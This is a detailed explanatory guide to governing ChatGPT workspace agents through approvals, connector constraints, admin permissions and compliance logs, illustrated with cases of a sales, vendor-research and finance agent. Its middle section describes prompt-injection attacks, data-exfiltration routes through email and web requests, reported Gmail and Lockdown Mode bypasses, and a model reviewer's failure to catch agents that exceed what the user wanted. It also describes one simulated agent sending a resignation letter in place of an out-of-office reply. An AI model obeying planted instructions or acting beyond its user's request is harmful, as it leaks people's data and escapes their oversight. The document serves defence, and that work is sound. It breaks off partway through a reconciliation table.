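Without the custom setting, a builder has to require approval for every write in an app or for none. One workaround is to turn off the action for sending email and set the rest of Gmail to "Never ask". The agent can then save drafts without asking for approval, and Priya sends them herself.

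OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* explains that these settings are separate from those for ordinary ChatGPT conversations. In an ordinary conversation, "Always ask" means that ChatGPT asks even before reading from an app, but for an agent's write actions it covers only changes. The defaults also differ. In June, OpenAI made ordinary ChatGPT ask by default only before "important actions", such as those that are hard to undo or might expose sensitive information.

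### Who approves, and what they see

OpenAI says the builder's settings determine when "end users" have to approve an action. So Priya approves the email to Lena, and the builder doesn't see the request. OpenAI describes no setting that would send the request to Priya's manager instead. A builder could instruct the agent to get the manager's agreement first, but the model might misread or miss the instruction.

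If the agent uses the builder's own Gmail account, as Maya's agent used her Drive, Priya would be approving an email that goes out under the builder's name.

An agent's approval request probably resembles the one in ordinary ChatGPT, though OpenAI has not published a detailed description of it. In ordinary ChatGPT, a card describes the app and the proposed action, and the user can deny it or allow it once, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*. Members of a managed workspace do not get the "Always allow" button that some personal users see.

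It is unclear whether the card includes the full text of an email. If the card only describes an email to Lena, Priya can't tell whether the price in it is right. The builder should check this in Preview, using their own address as the recipient.

### When nobody is there to approve

A sales team may want the agent to start as soon as a lead arrives, including at night. OpenAI lists this among the uses of its interface for outside software. A form on the team's website could start a run that summarises the account and creates a task for a salesperson.

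If the agent needs approval to create that task, OpenAI's server may accept the request without anything appearing in the CRM. OpenAI tells developers who see this to check the approval setting, among other things. It advises teams to approve only low-risk writes automatically, and to keep requiring approval for sensitive ones until they have reviewed the process with the person responsible for it.

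The "suspended" status in OpenAI's status check may cover a pending approval, though the definition doesn't mention approvals. Someone could presumably approve the action in the run's conversation. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone is notified, how long the request stays open or what happens when it expires. It doesn't answer these questions for scheduled runs either. If Lena fills in the form on Friday evening, she might get a reply on Monday or not at all.

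An agent running in a Slack channel can't pause for someone to sign in to an app. OpenAI does not say whether it can pause for an approval, or who could give one in a channel that may have dozens of people. There is presumably some way to get approval, since the feedback agent in OpenAI's guide for builders submits tickets only after approval.

The safest solution is to design unattended runs so that they need no approval. Acme's agent could save a draft email to Lena in Priya's inbox overnight. In the morning, Priya can correct the draft before sending it, which is better than an approval card that only lets her allow or deny the email.

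### Rules that limit what the agent may request

Priya also wants the agent to email her when a promising lead arrives. For this to work at night, the builder must turn on the sending action and turn off its approval requirement. The agent could then email Lena without approval too, unless the builder adds a Connector Action Constraint. The same kind of rule could have limited Maya's agent to reading one document.

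The builder opens the Gmail connection in the agent's settings, selects "Add constraint" and writes something like "Only send email to people at Acme", which ChatGPT turns into a rule. A similar example from OpenAI limits an agent to emailing addresses at openai.com.

When the model requests an action, it also supplies the details, such as the recipients, subject and text of an email. A constraint limits which details the app will accept. OpenAI has not published the format of its rules, but a sound version of this one would allow an email only if

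domain(*a*) = acme.example for every address *a* in To, Cc and Bcc.

Suppose the model requests an email to priya@acme.example saying that a draft to Lena is ready. The only recipient is at Acme, so the email goes out without approval. If the model requests an email to lena@clinic.example, the rule blocks it. OpenAI does not describe what happens next, but presumably the model receives notice of the failure and can report it to Priya. The rule should also block an email to Priya that copies Lena.

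The builder needs to read the generated rule carefully, because a small mistake could make it useless. A rule that only checks the To field would let the agent copy Lena in. One that checks whether an address ends in "acme.example" would also accept "notacme.example". If the Gmail app has separate actions for replying to an email or sending a saved draft, the builder needs to check that the rule covers them or turn them off. A mailing list at Acme may also forward messages to people outside the company.

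Constraints are available only for some apps and actions. Where they are available, they apply whether or not anyone is paying attention. OpenAI also lets administrators set such limits for the whole workspace.

Limiting the agent's CRM searches to new leads would not hide everything sensitive, because constraints don't filter what an app returns. Lena's record might include a colleague's note that her clinic pays its bills late, and the model could mention the late payments in its draft to Lena. The rule about recipients wouldn't prevent this, because Priya will send that email herself. She would have to notice the sentence before sending it.

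### Do people notice what they approve?

OpenAI does not appear to have published figures on how carefully people review requests from workspace agents. The best recent evidence is about Claude Code, a programming agent from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. It can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97%.

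Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. The more important measure is how often people stop a harmful request, which Anthropic tested in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers.

The testers did coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text differed from the real command, so approving the request did no damage.

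Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the dangerous command. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a separate AI model reviews the agent's actions, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers rejected six that auto mode had allowed. Neither stopped the remaining 110 commands, about one in ten of the total.

Testers also did worse in longer sessions, rejecting about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is consistent with approval fatigue, where people stop reading requests because they have approved so many. But the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest, so fatigue may not explain the whole drop.

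These figures probably make human review look worse than it would be at Acme. The testers had no stake in the project, while Priya knows her customers and would have to deal with the consequences of a bad email. A dangerous command is also harder to recognise than a wrong price in an email. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default.

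Even so, a rough calculation shows why the result matters. If the agent proposes 200 emails a week and one in 100 has a serious mistake, it will propose two bad ones each week. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of them will stop about one a month. To stop half, Priya would have to catch mistakes at nearly four times the testers' rate.

Auto mode also did better in data from real use, though this evidence is less conclusive. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

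However, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of individual requests. Part of the reason may be that users can reject a plan simply because they want the work done differently. But the difference also suggests that people pay more attention to one meaningful decision than to dozens of small ones.

### Which actions should need approval

Requiring approval for every write means nobody has to predict which ones will be harmful. At some companies, a seemingly trivial change, such as updating a lead's status in the CRM, might automatically send the customer a contract. Requiring approval for every write is also sensible for a new agent, while the team is still learning what mistakes it makes.

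After a few weeks, this becomes tedious. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a ChatGPT user complains about having to confirm every change to a task list in Notion, a note-taking and planning program. The user always approves these changes and wants to confirm only destructive ones, or to allow bulk edits for 30 minutes at a time.

People who get tired of approving requests may also turn them off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. Priya can't turn off requests for a shared agent, but a builder who gets enough complaints might switch it to "Never ask". A strict policy could then lead to less oversight than a moderate one.

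Requiring approval only for consequential actions avoids some of this, but somebody has to decide which actions those are. OpenAI's examples of actions that may need extra review in ordinary ChatGPT include sending an email and creating or editing a record. By that standard, nearly everything the outreach agent writes is consequential. Acme needs a narrower test, such as whether the action reaches someone outside the company and whether a colleague could easily undo it. The email to Lena would need approval because it goes outside the company and can't easily be undone. A note in the CRM wouldn't need approval, provided it doesn't trigger another action.

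Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer named Kai who makes a similar distinction. He uses auto mode for all his own coding but returns to manual approval when the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf.

The third option is automated review by a model, which avoids the lapses in attention that boredom might cause in a human reviewer. In the version Anthropic describes, the model sees the user's messages and the actions the agent requests, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but mistaken justification can't influence the decision. A quick first check flags anything suspicious, and the model then reasons about the flagged actions more carefully. If it blocks an action, the agent has to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the agent stops and asks the user. If there is no way to ask anyone, the run ends.

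In Anthropic's tests, this system wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the missed cases, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. This mistake could easily happen in sales work. If Priya types "follow up with this week's leads", she may want the agent to send emails or only to draft them.

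This type of reviewer would also miss many factual errors. It isn't given what the agent has read, so it can't check whether the discount in an email matches the one in the CRM. Anthropic says that auto mode does not replace careful human review when the stakes are high.

OpenAI does not list automatic review among the approval settings for workspace agents, so Acme can't simply choose it. Codex has an automatic review mode, but it is for coding.

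The outreach agent should probably ask for only a few approvals. It can save drafts and record contacts without asking, and a constraint can keep its own emails inside the company. Priya then only has to decide whether to send each lead's draft. Including the lead's score and the sources for any claim about the clinic would help her check the draft quickly.

She might still press Send 40 times without reading the drafts. Acme could check for this by borrowing Anthropic's method and occasionally putting a test draft in her inbox that contains an obvious mistake and is addressed to a colleague who knows about the test.

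## A vendor research agent: hostile instructions in what it reads

OpenAI's vendor risk agent, the Third-Party Risk Manager, reads far more text from strangers than Priya's outreach agent, which starts from a message submitted through a web form. When it checks a supplier, some of the web pages it reads belong to the supplier, which wants a good report, and almost anyone could have written the rest.

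Hana, who buys services for a group of hospitals, asks an agent like this to check a payroll company called Corvell. One of the pages it opens contains instructions for AI agents to do something Hana never asked for. This is prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material an AI system reads so that the system will follow them.

The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection", naming it after SQL injection, an attack in which a website's database runs a visitor's text as a command. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) distinguishes prompt injection, in which the user is usually the victim, from jailbreaking, in which users try to make a model break its own rules.

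### Why an agent might obey a web page

When Hana's agent opens a page, Codex adds the page's text to the prompt that holds the builder's instructions and Hana's request, and the model receives all of it as one sequence. Models are useful because they follow instructions written in ordinary language, but, as Willison explains, they cannot reliably tell whose instructions to follow.

An early attack could be as simple as adding a direct command to a Wikipedia article. Newer models mostly ignore such commands, and attackers now use social engineering, according to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). The hostile text may look like a routine business message. Some companies sell filters that inspect text before an agent sees it, but OpenAI says these usually miss well-developed attacks. To catch one on a page about Corvell, a filter might have to judge whether a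 plausible statement is a lie, often without the necessary context.

### Private data and a way out

An attacker can steal data from an agent that has what Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information outside.

If Hana's agent has only web search, an attacker can steal little apart from her request. The agent is more useful if it can also open the SharePoint folder of contracts and rival bids to compare Corvell's terms with those of other suppliers, and more useful still if it can email questionnaires to suppliers. But it then has all three parts of the trifecta, and a hostile page could lead it to email a competitor's bid to an outsider.

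Tools other than email can also leak data. Willison points out that a tool that requests a web address or loads an image can send stolen information to whoever runs the website. Web search might therefore both expose the agent to the hostile text and leak the private data. A search tool that reads only stored copies of pages would be safer, but OpenAI does not specify in its help article which kind workspace agents use.

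Corvell might only want a low risk rating. Text that persuades the agent to leave out a lawsuit could work even if the agent has no access to private data and cannot send messages. Willison's trifecta concerns data theft, so removing one part of it does not make the report trustworthy.

An injection can also outlast the run in which the agent reads it. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents in OpenAI's simulations copied hostile instructions into their own emails and files, where other agents could read them. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulations, but if a vendor report is saved in a shared folder, another agent might open it.

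### Two cases involving Gmail

The security company Radware found a flaw that made this kind of theft possible in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which, like Hana's agent, reads many sources and compiles a report. An attacker could have extracted sensitive data from personal or corporate Gmail accounts that users had connected to Deep Research. Insurance Journal reported on 18 September 2025 that OpenAI had fixed the flaw (*OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk*).

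In its March 2026 article, OpenAI describes a 2025 attack reported by outside researchers. A hostile email targeted someone using ChatGPT to research their inbox. The attack worked in 50% of tests. OpenAI does not name the researchers, but the attack closely resembles Radware's.

A year later another security company, Check Point, demonstrated a different way to steal data from a connected Gmail account without the victim noticing (Ofonagoro, 2026, *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Hijack a Victim's Session*). The attack needed a hidden instruction in the victim's ChatGPT session, and the data then left through one of OpenAI's internal services. *ChatGPT Vulnerability Enables Gmail Data Theft via Hidden Channel* (ThreatCluster, 2026) reports that OpenAI had shut that service down by 9 September 2026.

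Willison says companies usually fix such flaws by blocking the route the data took, as OpenAI did here. This stops that attack, but the model may still follow a hostile instruction if someone finds another route.

### What OpenAI says about its safeguards

When OpenAI launched workspace agents, it addressed this problem in one sentence, saying that built-in safeguards help agents stick to their instructions when they encounter misleading content, including prompt injection. It didn't say what the safeguards were.

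OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes the company's general defences for its products. OpenAI trains models to recognise and ignore injections, runs automated monitoring to block attempts, checks links and isolates code. It also pays outsiders who report new attacks and asks users to confirm important actions.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the AI attacker used in the training. Atlas is OpenAI's web browser, which includes an agent that can act on websites. The attacker proposes an injection, and a simulator shows how the browser agent would respond, including its private reasoning. The attacker revises the injection and tries again, often several times. OpenAI trains the agent on the attacks that succeed. In one such attack, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and the agent instead sent the user's chief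 executive a resignation letter.

OpenAI wrote in the same article that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams aimed at people. In its March 2026 article, it concluded that designers should limit the damage from successful attacks. For example, a company caps the refunds its support staff can give because it expects some customers to lie to them.

One such limit is Safe Url, which tries to detect when ChatGPT is about to send information from the conversation to a third party. ChatGPT then shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request. OpenAI says this covers browsing in Atlas and Deep Research. OpenAI published the article six weeks before it launched workspace agents and doesn't appear to have said since whether Safe Url covers them.

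### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI also offers Lockdown Mode, a stricter setting for people who handle sensitive information. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on 13 February for Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers customers. On 4 June, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts and to Business customers who manage their own subscription.

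Lockdown Mode mainly limits how data can leave ChatGPT. It allows ChatGPT to read only stored copies of web pages, and it turns off Deep Research, file downloads and agent mode, which is a separate feature from workspace agents. These restrictions apply even if the model doesn't recognise an attack. But a stored page can still contain hostile text, and OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* warns that such text may make an answer wrong. If Corvell only wanted a better rating, Lockdown Mode might not stop it.

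It is also unclear whether Lockdown Mode would help Hana's agent. OpenAI does not mention workspace agents in the help article, and it says the setting does not affect network access in Codex, the system these agents run on. The setting also doesn't automatically turn off apps in managed workspaces, so the agent might keep access to both SharePoint and email.

Willison (2026) infers from the existence of Lockdown Mode that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect data against a determined attacker. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, responded that Lockdown Mode suits people at elevated risk, who may find it worth the loss of features.

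Researchers got around the setting and gained access to a user's entire chat history, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*. Capstone Technologies Group's *ChatGPT Lockdown Mode Bypass Exfiltrates Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) credits Check Point with the discovery and says OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September.

### How often attacks succeed

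OpenAI's main test measures how often GPT-Red, an automated attacker, succeeds when it places malicious instructions in emails, web pages, files and other material an agent reads. Gray Swan, an independent company, ran a second test with 1,810 selected attacks on agents that write code, operate computers or use other tools. The attacks aimed at harms such as stealing data, destroying it or making unauthorised payments. Gray Swan estimated how often at least one of 15 attempts would succeed.

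| Model | Success per attempt, OpenAI's test | At least one success in 15 attempts, Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.87% | No figure |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | 8.5% |

The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published in September. The figure for GPT-6 Sol follows from the 97.13% resistance that Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*.

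Astra's improvement is large, but GPT-6 Sol, which belongs to the same GPT-6 family, failed almost 14 times as often as Astra in OpenAI's test. Builders of workspace agents can choose the model, so switching to a cheaper one might make an agent easier to attack.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a real breach. Most web pages contain no attack at all. On the other hand, an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

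1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If Hana's agent rereads a hostile page every week for a year, *n* is 52, and the chance of at least one successful attack is about 10% at Astra's rate and 86% at GPT-5.6 Sol's. The real figures could be much lower, because a model that resists a page once will probably resist it again. They could be higher if the attacker keeps rewriting the page. This is why Willison is unimpressed by products that claim to stop 95% of attacks, a rate he calls a failing grade in web security.

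Gray Swan's test allows for repeated attempts, but it may still overstate Astra's resistance to attacks. The attacks came from competitions in the first months of 2026, before Astra's release, so the attackers presumably could not tailor them to it.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a comparable figure for workspace agents. It doesn't discuss prompt injection or give any test results in its security overview for them. The model's scores are a useful guide, but an agent's risk also depends on its apps, its memory and whether anyone monitors its work.

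Researchers have found at least one serious flaw in workspace agents themselves. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) disclosed in July that an employee who clicked a malicious link could unknowingly create an attacker-controlled agent that had the employee's access and needed no approvals. *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that OpenAI has fixed the flaw and detected no abuse.

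### What would protect Hana's agent

Model training is the only main defence that works against every version of the attack, including the one that only improves Corvell's rating. With a model like Astra, the agent would probably ignore most hostile pages. But when training fails, Hana may not notice, because all she sees is a favourable report. She can reduce the risk a little by giving the agent a narrow task, such as summarising Corvell's last two annual accounts. OpenAI advises against broad requests because they make it easier for hostile text to redirect the agent.

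Approvals would help if the agent tried to email a rival's bid to a stranger. By default it would have to ask Hana first, and she might notice the address or the attachment. But she might miss a confidential price in an ordinary-looking questionnaire. The agent can probably open a web page without approval, so it might send data out through a web request without Hana ever seeing an approval card.

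Telling the model to ask first is a weaker safeguard than having the program require approval. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. A written policy on when to ask the user cut Sol's rate of data leaks from 14.1% to 8.8%. Astra's rate was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. The leaks did not necessarily involve an attacker, so these figures are not injection rates, but they suggest an agent can send out the wrong file even when nobody is trying to trick it.

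A Connector Action Constraint like the one on Acme's agent could allow email only to the hospitals' own addresses. This would block messages to outsiders even if a hostile page persuaded the agent to send them. But Hana wants the agent to send questionnaires to suppliers. A rule that allows email to Corvell would also let the agent send Corvell a competitor's bid, and Corvell has the clearest motive to plant the instructions. Hana could have the agent draft the questionnaires in ChatGPT and then send them herself, but a rule about email still wouldn't stop data from leaving through web search.

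Limiting the agent's access is the strongest protection against theft, because the agent can't leak a bid it can't open. Hana could use one agent with web search and no connected apps to research Corvell, then compare the findings with the contracts herself. If she uses a second agent for the comparison, it should have no web access and no way to send messages, since the first agent's report could contain instructions copied from a hostile page. Either arrangement is less convenient than a single agent. A hostile page could also still distort the report, so she should check Corvell against the official sanctions lists herself before she signs a contract.

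## An Enterprise workspace: what administrators can allow, see and stop

Hana has to rely on whoever built her vendor agent to restrict it sensibly, but an administrator can impose some restrictions on every agent in a workspace, whatever its builder prefers. Suppose Omar runs the ChatGPT Enterprise workspace of Brightwell, a furniture maker, and wants to give its 30-person finance department access to workspace agents.

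Agents are off in Enterprise workspaces until an administrator enables them. OpenAI recommends first checking that people are in the right groups, turning on the apps and skills those people need, and finding out which app actions can change data. It also recommends allowing custom MCP connections only for builders who need them.

### Five permissions

Administrators control agents through role-based access control, which means they attach permissions to roles and then assign people to the roles. Omar might divide the five permissions for workspace agents like this:

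| Permission | What it allows | Who gets it at Brightwell |
|---|---|---|
| Use agents | Browsing and running agents | All 30 people |
| Build agents | Creating, editing and duplicating agents | Four accountants |
| Publish agents | Listing agents in the company directory | Two of the four |
| Publish with agent-owned connections | Publishing agents that use one account for everyone | One of the two |
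| Use agents in Slack | Running agents in Slack channels | Nobody yet |

Publishing with agent-owned connections is risky because colleagues may reach the builder's private files through the agent, as Tom did with Maya's. OpenAI advises granting permission to publish this way only to people who understand the risk, and auditing agents' configurations regularly. The permission covers both personal and service accounts, so Omar can't use it to allow only service accounts.

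He can partly make up for this with the Manage domains setting, which restricts the accounts people can connect to an app by email domain. If he allows only Brightwell's domain, people can still connect their own work accounts but not private Gmail accounts.

Letting fewer employees build agents may also reduce the risk of attack. The flaw that Zenity disclosed in July let an attacker create an agent with an employee's access, and it presumably worked only on employees who could build agents.

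Withholding the publishing permission may not stop builders from sharing an agent. OpenAI describes the permission as covering publishing to the directory, but builders can also share agents by link. Omar should test whether a builder without the permission can still share one this way.

In August, OpenAI introduced three settings for eligible permissions in a role: On, Off and Default, which copies the setting for the whole workspace. A person with several roles has a permission if any of those roles grants it.

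Suppose Leila, an accountant, has a finance role with publishing set to Off and a project role with publishing set to Default. If publishing is on for the workspace, she can publish even though her finance role has it set to Off. Omar would be safer keeping publishing off for the workspace and turning it on in one small role. OpenAI's announcement doesn't list the eligible permissions, so he should check that agent permissions are included.

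### One action through every check

Leila builds an agent that collects documents for Brightwell's outside auditors, Penrose. The agent uses a service account for Google Drive. When a colleague asks it to share a spreadsheet of unpaid invoices with nadia@penrose.example, the model requests the sharing action.

This works only if Omar has enabled the Google Drive app for the finance roles and turned on its sharing action. Administrators can turn individual actions on or off in many apps, and can choose whether actions OpenAI adds later become available automatically. Omar selects "Disable new actions" so that an update can't give finance agents an ability he hasn't reviewed.

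The request must also satisfy any parameter constraints, which are rules like the one that kept the outreach agent's emails inside Acme. Leila can set them for her own agent, and Omar can set them for the whole workspace. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* gives the example of limiting file sharing in Google Drive to an approved company domain. Omar allows Brightwell's and Penrose's domains, so the request passes. A request to share the file with a Gmail address would fail, whatever Leila had told the agent to do.

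OpenAI says the model can take these constraints into account before requesting an action, and that ChatGPT can help the user rephrase a request that would violate one.

Leila must also have added Google Drive to the agent and allowed sharing in its settings. By default, the colleague then has to approve the action. Finally, the service account needs permission to share the spreadsheet, and Brightwell's Google settings must allow sharing outside the company.

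OpenAI has not published the order of these checks, but any one of them can block the action. By contrast, a user with several roles has a permission if any one of those roles grants it.

Now suppose the agent picks the payroll spreadsheet by mistake. Google Drive and the sharing action are still on, and Nadia's address is still at an approved domain. The constraint on recipients doesn't limit which file the agent shares. If the service account can share the payroll file, the only remaining safeguard is the colleague's approval.

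Omar could reduce this risk with the content controls that OpenAI introduced in October. For Google Drive, an administrator can allow or block whole shared drives, but not individual folders or files. If payroll is in the same shared drive as the invoices, Brightwell would have to move payroll to another drive. OpenAI doesn't specifically mention workspace agents in its description of these controls, so Omar should test them by asking the agent for a file in a blocked drive.

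The administrator also has to be careful with empty lists. According to OpenAI, an empty list of allowed drives blocks every shared drive, but an empty list in Manage domains lets people connect accounts from any domain.

Omar apparently cannot require approvals for every agent, because the workspace's approval settings cover only ordinary conversations. The whitepaper states that ChatGPT requires confirmation before it changes anything in an outside system, but this isn't true of an agent set to "Never ask". To be certain that no agent shares a file without approval, Omar has to turn off the sharing action.

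### What the logs contain

Enterprise and Edu customers can export records of their agents through OpenAI's Compliance Platform. According to OpenAI, the platform has an interface for looking up current information, such as an agent's configuration, and provides log files of past events, which nobody can alter once OpenAI has written them.

The agent log records changes to agents, the start and end of each run, the agent's messages, and its use of apps and skills. It also records when an agent reads, writes or deletes something in its memory. Each log file covers about ten minutes.

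Elastic, which makes software for searching logs, has published a list of the log fields it imports. When someone publishes an agent, the log can include its instructions, its model and, for each app, the allowed actions and the approval setting. Elastic's sample record is for a sales agent that can only read from Salesforce and has its approvals set to "never".

This gives Omar a partial substitute for requiring approvals. He could set up an alert for any newly published finance agent that can change data without asking for approval, then talk to its builder.

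For each run, the log can show whether a person, a schedule or another program started it, and the text of a user's opening message. This matters to finance staff because a question to an agent about a colleague's salary may end up in the log. Security companies also offer to analyse these records. Enkrypt AI, for instance, advertises that it monitors agents' instructions and the messages from their runs.

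The records of app use are less complete. Elastic lists fields for an action's name and whether it succeeded, but none for its parameters. If Leila's agent shares the payroll file, Omar might see in the agent log that the agent shared something, but not which file or with whom. For memory, Elastic lists a field for a file's location but not for its contents.

A separate log of app activity can include the full request and response. But OpenAI says coverage depends on the app and product, and tells customers to confirm it before relying on the log for compliance. Entries for background activity may also lack a conversation number, which would make them harder to match to a run. Omar should share a harmless file through the agent and check that the recipient's address appears in the logs.

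### Why the logs can't stop most mistakes

OpenAI's security overview says that 99% of events appear in a log file within 30 minutes, but OpenAI's whitepaper describes this as an objective, so customers should not treat it as a guarantee. Brightwell's own software then has to download the file, and someone has to notice the alert.

A finance agent that misreads its instructions and puts the wrong due date on one invoice every five seconds could change 360 invoices in half an hour. Even if OpenAI meets its target, one event in a hundred may take longer to appear, which would be about 50 a day out of 5,000.

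The logs can help Omar stop an agent that runs for hours or would repeat its mistake the next day. But sharing the payroll file takes about a second, so to prevent that Brightwell needs limits that apply before the action, such as constraints, approvals and a service account that cannot open the file.

The delay matters much less in an investigation. Each run has a number that links its events, and the log can show which version of the agent was running, so Omar can work out whether the wrong due dates began with a change to the instructions. OpenAI may deliver the same event more than once, so he first needs to remove duplicates using each event's own number. Otherwise, a simple count could overstate the damage.

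A more serious problem is that OpenAI keeps the log files for only 30 days. If the agent shares the payroll file on 5 October and Penrose reports it in January, the October logs will be gone. OpenAI tells customers who need the logs for longer to download them continuously. It doesn't recreate older logs for customers who start late, so Omar should have the downloads working before finance gets its first agent.

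### Finding and stopping an agent

On 6 May, two weeks after the launch, OpenAI added a list of a workspace's agents to the admin console. Workspace owners can open an agent to see its connected apps, memory files, schedules, recent activity and numbers of users and runs. From there, they can also open the agent in the builder to edit it.

The list is more useful for regular reviews than for emergencies. According to OpenAI's *Managing your tenant in Admin Console*, some usage figures in the console take up to 48 hours to update, but OpenAI doesn't specify the delay for agents. Omar could check the list once a month for agents that are no longer used but still have access to financial records.

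It is less clear how an administrator would stop an agent quickly. In its launch announcement, OpenAI said that administrators can suspend agents. The security overview, dated a week later, mentions only unpublishing and deleting them, in the admin console or through the Compliance Platform. "Suspend" may have meant unpublish. OpenAI doesn't explain in either document whether unpublishing an agent ends a run in progress or cancels the agent's schedules.

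Deleting an agent is a poor way to stop it in an emergency. OpenAI's help article warns builders that deletion is permanent, and Omar may want to examine the agent's settings and memory afterwards. Notion's *Manage Custom Agents with the Admin API* describes an off switch for each of Notion's own agents that keeps the agent's setup. Notion administrators can also pause every agent in a workspace.

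Omar can probably stop the damage sooner by cutting off the agent's access. If Brightwell disables the service account in Google, the agent should lose access to Google Drive even if the run continues. He could also turn off the Google Drive app in ChatGPT, which OpenAI says immediately triggers the deletion of stored credentials, but this could interrupt everyone else's work. It's better to give each agent its own service account so that Brightwell can disable one without affecting the others.

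Stopping the agent or publishing an earlier version of it doesn't correct the 360 due dates. OpenAI advises administrators to plan for review, approval, rollback and incidents before they widely release agents that can change outside systems. For Brightwell, this means checking that the accounting software keeps a history from which someone can restore the old dates, and deciding who may disable the service account at 8 p.m. on a Friday.

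The day after the launch, *OpenAI Workspace Agents Launch in ChatGPT* (Cole, 2026) advised buyers to check how much administrators can control and how much they can see through the compliance interface. By November, administrators could see their agents in fair detail but had weaker control over them. They had no documented way to require approvals for all agents or to pause a single agent, and OpenAI had acknowledged in April that they couldn't set a budget for one.

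Most outside commentary comes from companies that sell security or logging products, and they mainly explain how to use OpenAI's controls. None appears to have published a test of whether the logs capture everything an agent does or how quickly unpublishing an agent takes effect.

### How long OpenAI keeps the data, and where

The 30-day limit applies to the log files. OpenAI says agent data, including instructions, earlier versions, messages and the files agents create, follows the retention settings of the customer's plan and workspace. If an administrator deletes something through the Compliance Platform, nobody can recover it, though OpenAI may keep it internally for up to 30 days.

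Harmonic Security's *Securing ChatGPT Enterprise Guide* recommends setting a retention period for the whole organisation and says shorter periods are better for regulated industries. A shorter period limits how much an intruder could steal, but a finance department may have a legal duty to keep certain records for years. Brightwell could keep conversations in ChatGPT for a short time if it stores the logs and finished documents elsewhere.

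Data residency lets customers choose the region where OpenAI stores certain content. OpenAI says the commitment covers stored content in supported features, but not every processing step or outside service. If Brightwell chooses the European Union, some of what an agent handles may still leave the region. For example, a report that an agent saves in Google Drive is subject to Google's terms.

If Leila's agent looks up invoices through a custom MCP connection to a server that a supplier runs in the United States, the details it sends will leave the region. OpenAI tells customers to treat using such a connection as sharing data with an outside party, and makes them responsible for checking that the service meets their legal requirements.

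### Business and Edu workspaces

Omar would have fewer controls on the Business plan.

| | Business | Enterprise | Edu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents at launch | On | Off | Off |
| New apps | On by default | Generally off | Generally off |
| Access to apps by role | No, only for the whole workspace | Yes | Yes |
| Content controls for Google Drive | Not listed | Yes, where enabled | Not listed |
| Export of compliance logs | No | Yes, if eligible | Yes, if eligible |

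The Business plan's defaults are convenient for a small team, but an administrator who leaves them unchanged may find that colleagues have already built agents and connected them to company software. The first job is to turn off unnecessary apps. Business administrators can't turn apps off by role, so turning off Google Drive for finance would turn it off for everyone.

The lack of log exports matters most after a mistake. If a Business customer's agent shared the payroll file, the administrator could see the agent's activity in the admin console but could not download the detailed record of events. Administrators on this plan cannot automatically see members' private conversations either. They might have to ask the person who ran the agent what happened and check Google's record of who shared the file.

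## An accounting agent: evidence on whether the work is correct

Omar's settings limit which files Brightwell's agents can open and what they can change, but an agent that stays within those limits can still get the numbers wrong. Accounting is a good area to check for such errors because much of the work has a right answer.

OpenAI says its accounting team uses an agent to prepare key parts of the month-end close, the monthly routine of completing and checking a company's accounts. It says the agent finishes in minutes and produces workpapers, the documents that show where each figure came from. Like customers' reports of hours saved, this is a claim about speed and doesn't establish whether the work is correct.

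### Three tasks in the close

Suppose Leila builds a similar agent for Brightwell's November accounts. One of its tasks is reconciliation, which means comparing two records of the same thing and explaining any difference. The bank statement for 30 November shows $51,150, but Brightwell's ledger, its own record of transactions, shows $48,200. The agent finds three causes:

| | Bank statement | Ledger |
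|---|---|---|
| Balance on 30 November | $51,150 | $48,200 |
| Payment to a supplier that the bank has not yet processed | −$3,400 | |
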